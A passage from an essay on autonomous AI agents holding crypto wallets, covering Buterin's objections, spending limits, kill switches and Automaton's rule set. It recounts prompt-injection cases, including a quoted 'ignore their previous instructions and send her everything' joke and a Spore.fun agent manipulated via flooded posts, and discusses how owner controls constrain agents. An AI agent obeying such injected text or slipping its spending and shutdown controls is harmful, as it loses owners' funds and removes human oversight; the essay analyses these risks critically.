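That still leaves room for about 30 mistakes in 10,000 payments. The result also holds only for stories like those she tried, and a thief will look for a different kind. The writer Molly White made the same point as a joke when Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offered a tool to give any agent a wallet. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, she told the agents to ignore their previous instructions and send her everything.

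Something like this happened on Spore.fun. According to its developer, people flooded an agent's feed with posts about a certain coin until the agent "believed it owned that token". Trusted hardware can prove that nobody altered an agent's program, but it doesn't protect against this kind of manipulation, which leaves the program unchanged.

Published code was not quite as transparent as its admirers hoped. The DAO's investors could read its rules but still missed the flaw in them. Programmers could trace that flaw to particular lines, explain it and avoid it next time, whereas an AI model's tendency to be tricked isn't in any one line. Hu and colleagues add that an agent may record a mistake in its memory without changing the underlying model.

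This unpredictability can also be useful. Tomasz Stanczak, who founded the Ethereum company Nethermind, contrasted strict code with models that make "surprising decisions", and one developer in the study thought this made models better suited to social rules that change. Szabo's car lock could not take hardship into account. A model could read Ruth's letter from the hospital and give her another month to pay, but it might also give a month to a healthy borrower who writes a convincing letter.

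David Dao's project DeepGov uses AI "politicians" to help allocate money. Dao argues that these are more transparent than human politicians because anybody can rerun their decisions. Rerunning a decision helps check that no person interfered with it, but applicants can't use it to learn the decision beforehand, as they could with the storage contract.

Like Larimer's companies, Automaton has three laws, but their order is closer to Asimov's, and most people would probably prefer it. Automaton must never harm a human, even to save itself. It must earn its living honestly, and it must not deceive anyone, though it owes strangers no obedience. Larimer expected a network of computers to reject any action that broke the rules, whereas Automaton's laws are sentences that a model reads. The software stops the agent from editing them but does not guarantee that it will obey them. COAI Research's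 *Position* objects for this reason that a constitution is not alignment, meaning that it does not ensure an AI acts as its makers intend. The code is also open, so anyone can delete the laws before installing the software.

A common remedy is to put readable rules around the model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends strict policies between the agent, whose reasoning depends on probability and context, and the blockchain, which carries out instructions exactly. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes how the signing service Turnkey does this. The agent never has the private key. It sends a request to trusted hardware, which signs only if the request complies with the policy. With a limit of $50 a day, even a thoroughly deceived agent can lose no more than $350 a week.

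A spending limit works well for an agent with an owner. But if an agent without an owner has a limit of $50 and its server rent rises to $60, it will lose the server while it still has money in its wallet, unless somebody can raise the limit. Whoever can raise it has a good deal of control over the agent.

Hu and colleagues point out that a kill switch creates the same dilemma. Nobody can stop a faulty agent in sealed hardware without one if the host keeps running it, but adding one means users must again trust whoever holds it, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. Some interviewees wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, which in Buterin's terms would move people back towards the center.

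### Buterin changes sides

In 2014 Buterin wanted "automation at the center, humans at the edges". At the Ethereum conference in 2025 his slogan was instead "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". He saw several jobs for AI in a DAO, such as explaining complicated choices, taking part as one player among many, or applying a judgement that people had first reached together. That August he complained that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reports that he preferred open models that people can steer and edit as they go, and thought more human input was also safer.

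Buterin's reply to Wen on 19 February 2026 began, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his main objection, to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. A chatbot user sees each answer and can correct it within seconds. The creator of an Automaton might read its logs once a week, and until then the program's main feedback is its bank balance. Ten dollars from spam looks the same in a balance as ten dollars from a useful service. Buterin thought the longer distance would produce "slop" for now and, once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that was bad for humanity.

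He also denied that Wen's agents were sovereign, because they relied on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Ethereum, he wrote, was meant "to set us free", as quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. His point about models is only partly right, since Automaton can also use Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone may download, and Truth Terminal was built on Llama. An agent using an open model doesn't have to depend on the company that trained it, but it still depends on whoever owns the computer it runs on. The best models are still closed, so an agent that has to compete for work may still rent one.

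Buterin did change his mind, but less than the two slogans suggest. The software he had wanted at the center would follow fixed rules rather than be an AI, and it could not judge the work it paid for. Language models can make a decent attempt at judging that work, but they are unpredictable, which his fixed rules were meant to avoid.

Wen defended the work in an interview the same day, saying it is safer to build such agents in the open, where people can watch them develop, than in private. Nancy collected replies from others in the industry, including Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, who called it futile to tell people what not to build and wanted to shape the platforms on which such agents run. Buterin had also said that rapid progress would happen regardless, but he concluded that the task was to choose its direction. Dai and Buterin could agree on much, including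 platforms with spending limits. Dai's argument does not establish that Automaton is such a platform, since anyone can copy its code, remove the limits and run it elsewhere.

Nader Dabit, formerly of the blockchain company Eigen Labs, welcomed the experiment because he thought people in crypto talk too much and build too little. If the idea was bad, he said, it should die naturally. That is a reasonable policy for an agent that spends $39, earns nothing and stops, but Buterin was worried about agents that learn to earn enough to cover their costs.
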